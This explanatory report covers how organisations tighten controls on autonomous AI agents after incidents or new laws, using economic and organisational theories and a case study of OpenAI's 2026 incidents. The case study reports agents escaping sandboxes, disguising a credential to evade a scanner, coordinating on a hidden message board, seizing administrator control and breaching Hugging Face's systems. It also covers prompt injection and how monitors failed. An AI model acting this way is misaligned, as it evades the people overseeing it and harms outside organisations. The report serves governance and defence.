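# How organisations tighten governance of autonomous AI agents after security incidents or new regulation

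## What is an autonomous AI agent, and which of its controls can be tightened?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' queries, process documents and arrange bookings. To do this work, an agent needs access to systems such as a customer database or a payment service. That access also lets it delete the wrong records, pay the wrong people, or give confidential data to someone who has tricked it.

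Agent governance is an organisation's rules and technical controls on what its agents may do, who is accountable for them and how it monitors them. Governments have started to publish advice on it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework in January 2026, and CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance with Australian, Canadian, New Zealand, British and other American agencies on 1 May. A security incident is an event in which an agent, or someone misusing it, caused harm or gained access it should not have had. Such an incident is an obvious reason to make the rules stricter, as is a new law. Measuring how often either one has that effect requires knowing which controls can be tightened.

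### Agents, chatbots and ordinary software

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, offers a workable test, which is whether the system runs in a loop. An agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats the process. A language model does the planning, while a surrounding program, the "harness", turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The model cannot access a database on its own. It produces a request that other software carries out or refuses, and much of agent governance happens at that point.

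*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) compares agents with chatbots and scripted office automation for small and medium-sized firms. A chatbot answers questions, and scripted automation runs steps that someone fixed beforehand. An agent can understand a request, check it against company records, draft a reply, open a ticket, ask for approval and write up the outcome.

The difference between agents and ordinary software matters most for security. An engineer can read a conventional service's code and list every call it might make. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that nobody can do this for an agent, because the model chooses each action and its details (which customer, what amount) while the program is running. Both work for a company that builds agent controls, but their argument doesn't depend on its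 product. An organisation can still list the tools it has given an agent, but the list does little to show what the agent might do if it includes a web browser or a command line, through which an agent can do most of what a person at a keyboard could.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it may do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides when and how to do them. An organisation can restrict the action-space, for example by removing the agent's delete function, or reduce its autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure or wait for a person's approval.

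### Developers and deployers

The developer trains the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, such as a bank, a shop or a ministry. Other firms often supply deployers with ready-made agents or the tools that agents connect to. An AI company that uses its own agents is both developer and deployer. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, whoever built the parts.

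Developers and deployers can tighten different controls. A developer can retrain a model, restrict who may use it, or change a product's default settings. A deployer decides which of its own systems the agent can reach and who has to approve what, but it depends on its suppliers for some controls. Where a product lacks separate keys for each agent or a record of tool use, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or giving the agent a more limited task.

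### The controls

The first control is an inventory of the agents in use, each with a named owner. Koch and Wellbrock want a business owner and a technical owner on record, plus a one-page charter giving the agent's purpose, data sources, forbidden actions and shutdown procedure. Inventories go out of date because anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent. Security staff call an agent they do not know about a shadow agent, and most other controls are never applied to it. Organisations can tighten this control by checking the inventory against the agents that are running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the text of the joint guidance, recommends doing this periodically and denying access to any agent or key missing from the inventory.

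An agent also needs its own identity and credentials. Many organisations take the shortcut of running it on an employee's login, so the logs record the agent's actions as the employee's. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by Koch and Wellbrock, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from employees'. A stricter organisation gives each agent a separate identity and replaces permanent keys with credentials that expire within minutes or when the job ends, so a stolen credential soon stops working.

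Permissions are an agent's rights to read, change or delete something in a given system. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. The company could have removed the right to change contracts, or checked permissions at every request instead of once at the start. It could also have made the permissions more specific, since Oswal and Cadeddu note that permission to reach a payment system does not specify which payments the agent may make.

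Approval rules require a named person to agree before an action takes effect. They differ from permissions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the case of a refund that falls within the agent's authorised limit and may still call for a manager's decision. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run computing infrastructure, grades the requirement by risk:

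- Reading is automatic everywhere.
- Changes to live systems need approval.
- Deletions need approval even in a development environment, and on live systems the software refuses them outright.

Each approval in that design covers one exact action and then expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. More approvals do not always mean more control, because a supervisor who approves two hundred requests a day is a weak check. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes placing the requirements at the point where an action becomes irreversible, without restricting the agent's planning, much as institutions have long governed physicians and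 financial officers.

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what agents do, during or after the work. An organisation can tighten it by logging more, by setting thresholds that trigger an alert, or by having serious alerts halt the agent until someone has reviewed them. It can also store logs where agents have no write access to them, as the Australian Signals Directorate wants, because an agent that can edit its own record can erase the evidence. The practical difficulty is that agents produce long, repetitive logs, and if nobody reads them, they help only after the damage is done.

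A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. IMDA recommends one particularly for high-risk work such as running code. An organisation can tighten a sandbox by cutting off its internet access or shortening the list of addresses it can reach.

Limits on time and volume catch failures in which each action looks acceptable but the total does not. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent a budget of tool calls, changes and spending. It also adds a circuit breaker that stops the work and hands it to a person after repeated failures or refusals.

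A kill switch stops an agent at once and cuts its access. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks the switch before every action, so a stop takes effect at the next step rather than when a credential expires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions how much kill switches can do. Someone has to foresee the events that should trigger a shutdown, which is hard when agents face novel situations. A kill switch also cannot reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

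The last control is retirement. An agent left over from a finished trial may keep its credentials and permissions with nobody monitoring it. Expiry dates help, and so does the rule about unregistered keys, because an agent's key stops working once staff remove the agent from the register.

### Written rules and enforced controls

Most of these controls can be either written rules, which rely on people or the agent obeying them, or enforced controls, where software outside the agent blocks an action whatever the agent attempts. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. An administrator can mark an action as allowed, needing confirmation or denied, and a denial applies even if a narrower rule allows the action.

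Instructions are not a reliable control because a model may ignore or misread them, and outsiders can replace them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that security staff should treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a remedy, a policy layer that checks each request to use a tool before letting it through. The layer became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

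Enforced controls fail as well, usually because someone wrote them badly. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning "git push" (which sends code to a shared store) misses the same command in a slightly different form, and it directs users to a sandbox when a restriction has to hold. In an AWS example, a shop's policy excludes limited-edition goods from bulk discounts, and an administrator adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The new policy is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy blocked. Even in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example meant to permit refunds of "$500 or less" has code that permits only amounts below $500.

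Written rules are still useful for questions of judgement that a threshold can't settle, such as whether a complaint sounds genuine. An approval rule usually combines a written rule with a software control, because software can hold the refund but only a person can read the request with care.

### An invented example: the refund agent

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can read orders, issue refunds and delete accounts. Its instructions are to refund lost parcels and to ask a supervisor about any refund above £200, but nothing outside the agent enforces either instruction. One night, a fault in the courier's data marks 3,100 delivered parcels as lost. The agent contacts all the customers and refunds them an average of £40 each. By morning the shop has paid out £124,000 that it did not owe, and it then changes the rules.

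| Control | Before | After | Form of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No entry | Head of customer service listed as owner | Written |
| Identity | Shares the website's login | Own login; credentials expire hourly | Enforced |
| Permission: orders | Reads all orders | Reads only the current customer's orders | Enforced |
| Permission: accounts | Deletes on request | Cannot delete; passes the request to staff | Enforced |
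| Approval | Instructions say to ask above £200 | Payment software holds refunds above £100 for a supervisor | Enforced |
| Refund policy | Refund lost parcels | Instructions add: look for proof of delivery first | Written |
| Volume | No limit | Refunds stop after 50 in an hour until a manager restarts them | Enforced |
| Monitoring | Logs kept, nobody assigned | Manager reads the refund log every morning | Written |
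| Kill switch | Staff must phone the supplier | Duty manager can cut access at once | Enforced |
| Testing | New versions go straight to customers | Staff try them in a sandbox first | Written |
| Retirement | Trial version still has a working key | Key revoked; unused keys lapse after 30 days | Enforced |

The agent had obeyed its instructions. Neither enforcing the old £200 rule nor adding the new £100 threshold would have changed anything, because the typical refund was £40. The hourly limit does address this failure, because it would have stopped the agent after 50 refunds, or about £2,000. The proof-of-delivery instruction might have prevented the incident, provided the agent followed it and the courier's proof was not wrong too. Several of the other changes are sensible but have little to do with what went wrong, and the same may be true of other long lists of reforms that companies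 present after an incident.

### What counts as tightening

A change counts as tightening when it is specific, in force and checkable. A specific change names the action, system or limit and shows that the new rule is narrower than the old one (the discount policy above would fail). A change is in force when it governs agents at work today, not when it is still a plan or a pilot. It is checkable when someone other than the person announcing it could verify it, for instance from a product's settings, an auditor's report, or a test refund that the software should refuse. Reid and colleagues call such checks "assurance", meaning activities that test whether the controls work as intended.

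If the shop had said only that it had "strengthened oversight of its AI systems", a customer could not have tested the claim, because it names no action or limit. "Since Monday, refunds stop after 50 in an hour" is a much better statement, and better still if an auditor has seen the limit operate. Written rules can also be checked when following them leaves a record, such as the signatures and dates from a daily log review. An announcement alone is weaker evidence, because a company that has just had an incident has a strong reason to sound reassuring.

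## Why would an organisation wait for an incident or a law before acting?

A company could adopt most controls on an agent the day it deploys the agent. But controls cost money, and many slow the agent down, for example by making it wait for approval. The simplest explanation for delay is that the company weighs these drawbacks against the losses it expects and decides that the controls are not yet worth having. An incident or a law then changes the comparison. Economists have a standard model of this choice, but organisation theorists offer other accounts in which the comparison matters much less.

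### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, the vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm cannot influence the attackers, but it can spend an amount z on protection. S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

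With no extra spending, the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the expected loss to S(z, v)L. The firm therefore picks the z that maximises its net benefit:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security makes a breach less likely, but helps less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. A firm that follows this rule accepts some risk of a breach, because removing the remaining risk would cost more than it saves.

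"The Economics of Information Security Investment" uses S = v/(αz + 1) as one formula for the probability of a breach after a firm spends z dollars on security. Here v is the probability without that spending, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a breach would cost the firm L dollars, the best level of spending is z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α. If vαL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

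### A worked example

Suppose a firm runs an agent with access to its customer database. For simplicity, the example treats an attack this year as certain, so v is the probability of a breach and L is its full cost. The numbers are invented. L is $10 million, and α is 0.00001, which means that the first $100,000 of spending halves the probability of a breach.

The security staff estimate v at 2%, and the best amount to spend is about $41,000. Then an outsider tricks the agent into sending out part of the database, and the staff raise their estimate to 8%. Later a law adds a penalty of $10 million per breach.

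| Situation | v | L | Best spending | Breach probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 2% | $10 million | $41,000 | 1.4% |
| After the incident | 8% | $10 million | $183,000 | 2.8% |
| After the law | 8% | $20 million | $300,000 | 2.0% |
| Law still in force, estimate back at 2% | 2% | $20 million | $100,000 | 1.0% |

The incident may have changed only the firm's opinion of the danger, in which case the firm had waited because it was badly informed. If v was 8% all along, the firm was spending $41,000 when it should have spent $183,000, and the mistake cost it about $141,000 a year in expected losses, net of the money it saved. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to estimate these probabilities. Estimating them is even harder for agents, because few firms have used agents long enough to have a record of losses.

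An estimate that rose after an incident can fall again over a few quiet years as memories fade. The last row of the table shows that spending would then return to $41,000 without the law, but the firm would still spend $100,000 with it. However, a penalty counts only to the extent that the firm expects to pay it. If regulators fined one breach in ten, the $10 million penalty would add only $1 million to L, and spending after the incident would rise from $183,000 to about $197,000.

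Fixed costs give a firm another reason to wait. The model leaves them out, but software that holds an agent's payments for approval costs money before it stops any payments. Suppose installation costs $50,000. At a vulnerability of 2%, the best level of further spending brings a net gain of only $17,000, which doesn't cover installation, so the firm does nothing. At 8% the gain is $334,000, so the firm pays the $50,000 and spends another $183,000. To an outsider, the firm seems to have ignored a risk and then panicked, although it applied the same rule both times. Gordon and Loeb note that higher fixed costs widen the range of low vulnerabilities at which a firm should spend nothing.

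Discovering a serious vulnerability can also lead a firm to spend less. Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(αz+1), describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect as v approaches 1. In their example, where L is $400,000, the firm spends nothing when v is below about 10% or above about 70%. A firm that discovers its agent is nearly indefensible might therefore stop paying to defend it. A real firm could also switch the agent off, an option the model does not include.

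### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. The formula in the worked example has a ceiling of 25%, and the first three rows of the table come to 21%, 23% and 19%. So a security budget that is small compared with the cost of a breach doesn't prove negligence.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not. In his example, a firm may need to spend up to 50% of the expected loss, and close to 100% if one technical condition is dropped. Lelarge, in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), proved that the limit holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk that each dollar removes never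 rises as spending grows. Both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas meet this condition, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which credits the mathematician Baryshnikov with finding Lelarge's result independently.

Let S* be the breach probability left at the best spending z*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/(S*L) of the remaining breach probability. Log-convexity means every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so v must be at least S* multiplied by e^(z*/(S*L)). Writing y for z*/(S*L) and rearranging gives z* ≤ y·e^(−y)·vL. Since y·e^(−y) is never larger than 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

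Willemson's counterexample is a risk that the firm can remove completely for a fixed sum. As spending nears that sum, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining risk. Some agent controls may be like this. An inventory that misses one forgotten agent with a working key still leaves a way in, so the last stage of the search could be worth more than the first. The 37% rule is no guide to such controls. It also does not cover a loss large enough to bankrupt the firm, because Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes and assume a firm that is indifferent to risk, whereas a more cautious firm would spend more.

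### Harm to others

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L includes only the firm's own losses. If an agent leaks customers' data or damages a supplier's systems, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the firm's security budget. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model this, and refer readers to *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology.

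Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, so liability seems to have led them to spend the money better, as well as giving them a reason to spend it. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 to protect their own machines, but not $1 to stop criminals using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

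Suppose, in the worked example, that a breach costs the firm $10 million and its customers another $10 million. If everyone's losses count, L is $20 million and the right amount to spend after the incident is $300,000. The firm counts only its own losses, so it spends $183,000. A penalty equal to the customers' loss would raise its spending to $300,000, which is the basic economic argument for a law. An incident alone would not do this, however much the firm learns from it, unless the customers can sue or take their business elsewhere.

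Lelarge extends the problem to connected networks, where each user's protection makes the others safer. Security spending in his model is always inefficient because users do not gain from the safety they give others. Sometimes each user also has more reason to buy protection when many others have it, so everyone can remain unprotected while waiting for others to buy it first.

### Does a breach damage a firm's reputation?

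If customers leave after a breach, the firm has some reason to take account of the harm to people outside it. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, followed 45 companies from 2002 to 2018 and found that a measure of their brands rose by 26–29% after an average breach but fell by 5–9% after the largest and most prominent ones. If that is right, firms have little reputational reason to prevent ordinary breaches.

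FDD's *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?* (2020), a memo by Makridis on an earlier draft, explains that the brand data came from a survey of senior business executives and combined how well they knew a company with how favourably they saw it. News of a breach can make an obscure company better known without making anyone trust it more, which may explain the increase. The estimates also changed a good deal between versions, and the memo reports a fall of 14–18% after the largest breaches.

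*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) used consumer surveys of regard and loyalty, and found that brands were weaker after a breach. Share prices fell by 1–1.5%, or $10–15 million for a company worth $1 billion. Akey and colleagues' 2024 working paper covers 287 breaches between 1999 and 2015, far more than Makridis had. Consumers' regard is also closer to what a shop or bank stands to lose than executives' familiarity with its name. The newer study is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that reputation adds something to L even after breaches of ordinary size.

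The working paper also contains a small model in which waiting makes some sense. A firm can pay in advance to protect its reputation, or pay to repair it after a breach. Spending on repair comes later, is needed only if a breach happens, and can be directed at the people the breach upset. In the model, the best plan always includes some spending on both. This argument applies to reputation, though, and a deleted database is harder to restore than goodwill.

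### Learning from failure

The economic model treats a firm as one careful decision-maker with, at worst, poor information. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), started instead from how managers behave. Firms run on routines and targets, and managers look for better ways to do things when results fall below a target, rather than continually. They look first close to where the problem appeared and to what the firm already does, and they stop when they find something good enough.

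Under this theory, organisations wait by default. If an agent has caused no trouble, managers have no problem to solve, so nobody does the calculation that might have justified stricter controls. After an incident, the theory predicts a specific repair close to the failure. The online shop whose agent refunded thousands of delivered parcels would limit refunds per hour, but would be less likely to ask whether the same agent should be able to delete accounts. An organisation changes only as much as it must to make the problem go away, which may be far less than the expected loss would justify. The repair should last, because it becomes part of the routine and nobody has a reason to revisit it.

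### Threat rigidity

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a less flattering account in 1981. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise the theory's definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. Staw and his co-authors argued that under threat, people take in less information, relying on fewer sources and on what they already know. Control also shifts to fewer people at higher levels, with more formal procedures and often cost-cutting. Both effects push the organisation towards whatever response it knows best.

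After an agent incident, an organisation might impose bans, freeze new projects and require a senior manager to approve everything. These restrictions can be severe but cost little, so the firm's security budget might hardly change. They may also fail to address the cause. For example, if the agent did damage because it shared an employee's login, sending every request to a senior manager leaves the shared login in place.

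The theory predicts that threatened organisations tighten up only under some conditions, and that doing so can sometimes help them, though later writers often leave out both qualifications. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, people unite when they blame an outside source and expect to win. When they blame their own organisation's failings, or expect to lose, dissent grows, leaders lose authority and control loosens. A hacker who tricks an agent and an engineer who gives it the wrong permissions could therefore have opposite effects, even if the same records are lost. Rigidity can help when conditions have changed only a little, because a familiar response may still be right. It does most harm when old lessons no longer apply. Revoking a stolen key is a familiar response that works for agents too, but reviewing code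 before release works much less well for them.

The theory has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Staw and his co-authors based it on existing research, and much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the four decades of research that followed and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. They call for research on which threats produce rigidity and how the effects change over time. The theory is therefore a weak basis for predicting how long restrictions will last.

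### Imitation and legal pressure

A firm may also tighten its controls without having had an incident, because other firms have done so. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, and identified three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a firm depends on, such as a large customer that sets security conditions in its contracts.
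- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that they consider successful.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. Security managers with similar training, who attend the same conferences and move between employers, bring similar ideas about good practice.

None of these requires evidence that the copied practice works. Organisations are likely to imitate each other in governing agents, because little is settled about how much control is enough. A manager who cannot estimate v can still find out what a respected competitor does, and may prefer to wait for an example to follow. Government guidance like Singapore's gives many organisations the same model at the same time.

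The account predicts similar changes across many firms at about the same time, including firms that had no incident and whose agents do quite different work. How much a firm changes depends on the law or on what leading firms do, regardless of its own risk. The Gordon–Loeb model implies that a small or rarely enforced penalty should have a small effect, because firms only weigh costs against expected losses. On this account, firms also want customers, investors and officials to regard them as respectable, so many will comply with a law that has hardly any penalty. The changes should last as long as the law or custom behind them.

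In Lelarge's economic model of networks, a firm may have less reason to protect itself once others have done so, because their protection already makes it safer. A firm that imitates others would protect itself anyway.

### Rules adopted for show

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that many formal rules exist because outsiders expect them. An organisation that has the expected policies and departments looks competent, which helps it win money, customers and official approval, whether or not the policies improve its work. Following them strictly may even hinder the work. Organisations therefore keep the formal rules separate from daily work, a practice called decoupling. They also avoid close inspection because it would expose the difference.

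After an agent incident, a company might adopt an AI policy, set up an oversight committee and create a new job title, but leave its agents' permissions unchanged. It might require human approval of every payment but let staff approve payments a hundred at a time. On this account, the company quickly makes large, visible changes but does little to change what its agents can do. The policy may last for years because keeping a rule that nobody applies takes little effort.

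This can happen without dishonesty, because the people who write a policy may believe in it but lack the authority to change the software. Outsiders can test this account if they can compare the policy with an agent's actual permissions or with the log of approvals.

### What each account predicts

These explanations can all be partly true of one company. For example, a firm may adopt an approval rule in response to a law and copy the wording from a competitor's policy, and its staff may then ignore the rule. A single announcement after an incident is consistent with all of the explanations. To tell them apart, one needs to know whether the new control addresses the incident's cause, whether firms without an incident also adopted it, whether software enforces it, and whether it is still in place two years later.

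| Account | Size of change | Kind of change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit (Gordon and Loeb) | Depends on the firm's own expected loss; may be zero | Controls that reduce that loss most per dollar | Until the firm's estimate of the risk falls; longer under an enforced penalty |
| Learning from failure | Enough to make the problem go away | A specific repair close to the failure | Long, once it is routine |
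| Threat rigidity | Severe restrictions, often with little new spending | Bans, central approval and other familiar measures; looser control if people blame the organisation itself | Unclear; perhaps as long as people feel threatened |
| Imitation and legal pressure | Set by the law or by leading firms | Similar controls across firms, with or without an incident | As long as the law or custom lasts |
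| Rules adopted for show | Large on paper, small in practice | Policies, committees and job titles | Long for the written rule; little practical change to begin with |

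## What did AI developers change after their agents entered other companies' systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and had left off some of their usual safeguards for the test. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

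Over the next four months, OpenAI published dated accounts of what it had changed. In September, another of its agents got past an internet restriction, which tested the first round of changes in practice. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents in these cases, and most of the evidence about the changes comes from the company itself.

### A pause before the July incident

OpenAI had already paused access to one model after problems in internal use, although no outside company had been harmed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes the model, which was built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, it kept going where earlier models would have given up. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox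 and also posted them on a public code-sharing site. In another case, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, not just each step. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tried the new safeguards on a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, though it gave no figures.

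By 20 July OpenAI's staff had been using the model again for several weeks, so the pause came before the intrusion at Hugging Face. An organisation can evidently tighten its controls after a near miss. But OpenAI kept its changes close to where the failure had occurred, as Cyert and March's theory of learning would predict. It had found that a persistent model may look for a way out of its sandbox, yet it did not run its behaviour monitors on the cyber security tests that went wrong in July. On the day OpenAI published the account, its staff were working out that their test agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems.

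### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and a technical report it released the same day list several earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber security test. They found the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

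On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to pass messages. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, removed a shared login from new jobs and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

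Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's internal systems set off an investigation, which on 20 July connected the alert to the breach. OpenAI made its role in the breach public on 21 July.

The restrictions of 5 and 6 July were specific and in force, but they held for about two days. Staff had closed the routes they knew about, then restarted the same tests with agents that were still looking for other routes. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote "could have".

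OpenAI also found that much of the protection it needed already existed. In its new test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. Testers had a reason to leave some safeguards off, since they cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. This reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only watches and raises alerts can run without affecting the result.

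### What OpenAI changed in July and August

On 20 July, as emergency measures, OpenAI blocked the test from running and initially cut off outbound network access for jobs in the affected research environment. It moved those jobs into stronger sandboxes and later removed the service that the agents had misused. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. With a complete inventory, they might have shut it down with the others six days earlier.

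OpenAI announced its longer-term changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on both 18 and 26 August. The announcement does not date the two-week pause, but the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first halt in July.

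OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Earlier monitors had covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not all research involving tools. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest, uses tools. OpenAI required monitoring of all tool use by Astra, the next model, after deciding on 7 August that it might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own risk framework.

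The monitoring works in stages, so that the expensive checks run only on suspicious activity. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language trade report, describes the system as it stood in October:

- Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of what they did not flag, in case they miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.
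- A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
- An investigating agent can read the agent's full history and run code in a sandbox to work out what happened.
- For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the history with network records before deciding whether to call a person.

OpenAI set two deadlines in August. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, they would have needed to establish that the alarm was false. Neither deadline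 covers the time between the start of the activity and its detection.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's work takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work itself, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. The company also says the security changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but does not quantify them. If these reports are accurate, they are evidence that OpenAI did not adopt the rules only for show.

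OpenAI's account only partly shows how much of this the incident caused. The incident almost certainly prompted the measures of 20 July, which followed within a day of the discovery and dealt with the systems involved. OpenAI attributed the August changes to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra's abilities, and the strictest monitoring rule followed directly from that evidence. It also says that many of its new training methods were in development well before July. The incident probably brought some changes forward and extended others to work they would not otherwise have covered.

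Some of the changes were also unfinished. The "Changes made" sections of the August technical report include tools to find and halt tests across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, but OpenAI was still developing both. One of the problems in September was stopping an agent.

### The September incident

On 20 September an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. According to an OpenAI report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. It does not seem to have damaged anything, but the agent had again reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI believed was closed.

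The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, by contrast, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them.

Stopping the agent went much worse. The training run should have halted automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI put the alert in its most serious category, its staff overran the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

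The network controls failed too. In August OpenAI had described a design in which no single compromised job or service could open a route to the internet, but in this incident one gap was enough to open one. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

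| Control | Position after the July incident | What happened on 20 September | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Tighter network controls, with extra layers for risky work | One gap let the agent out | Two more blocks; no live internet in frontier training |
| Monitoring | Extended to more training and testing | Alert within 15 minutes | Tests of the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks |
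| Decision to stop | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, for the most serious alerts | Run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | Monitors can order a stop themselves |
| Means of stopping | Company-wide tools still in development | Automatic stop failed | Central system halts output within 35 seconds |
| Safety case | In place for this run | Assumed the agent could not get out | Approved safety case required for every research job that runs an agent |

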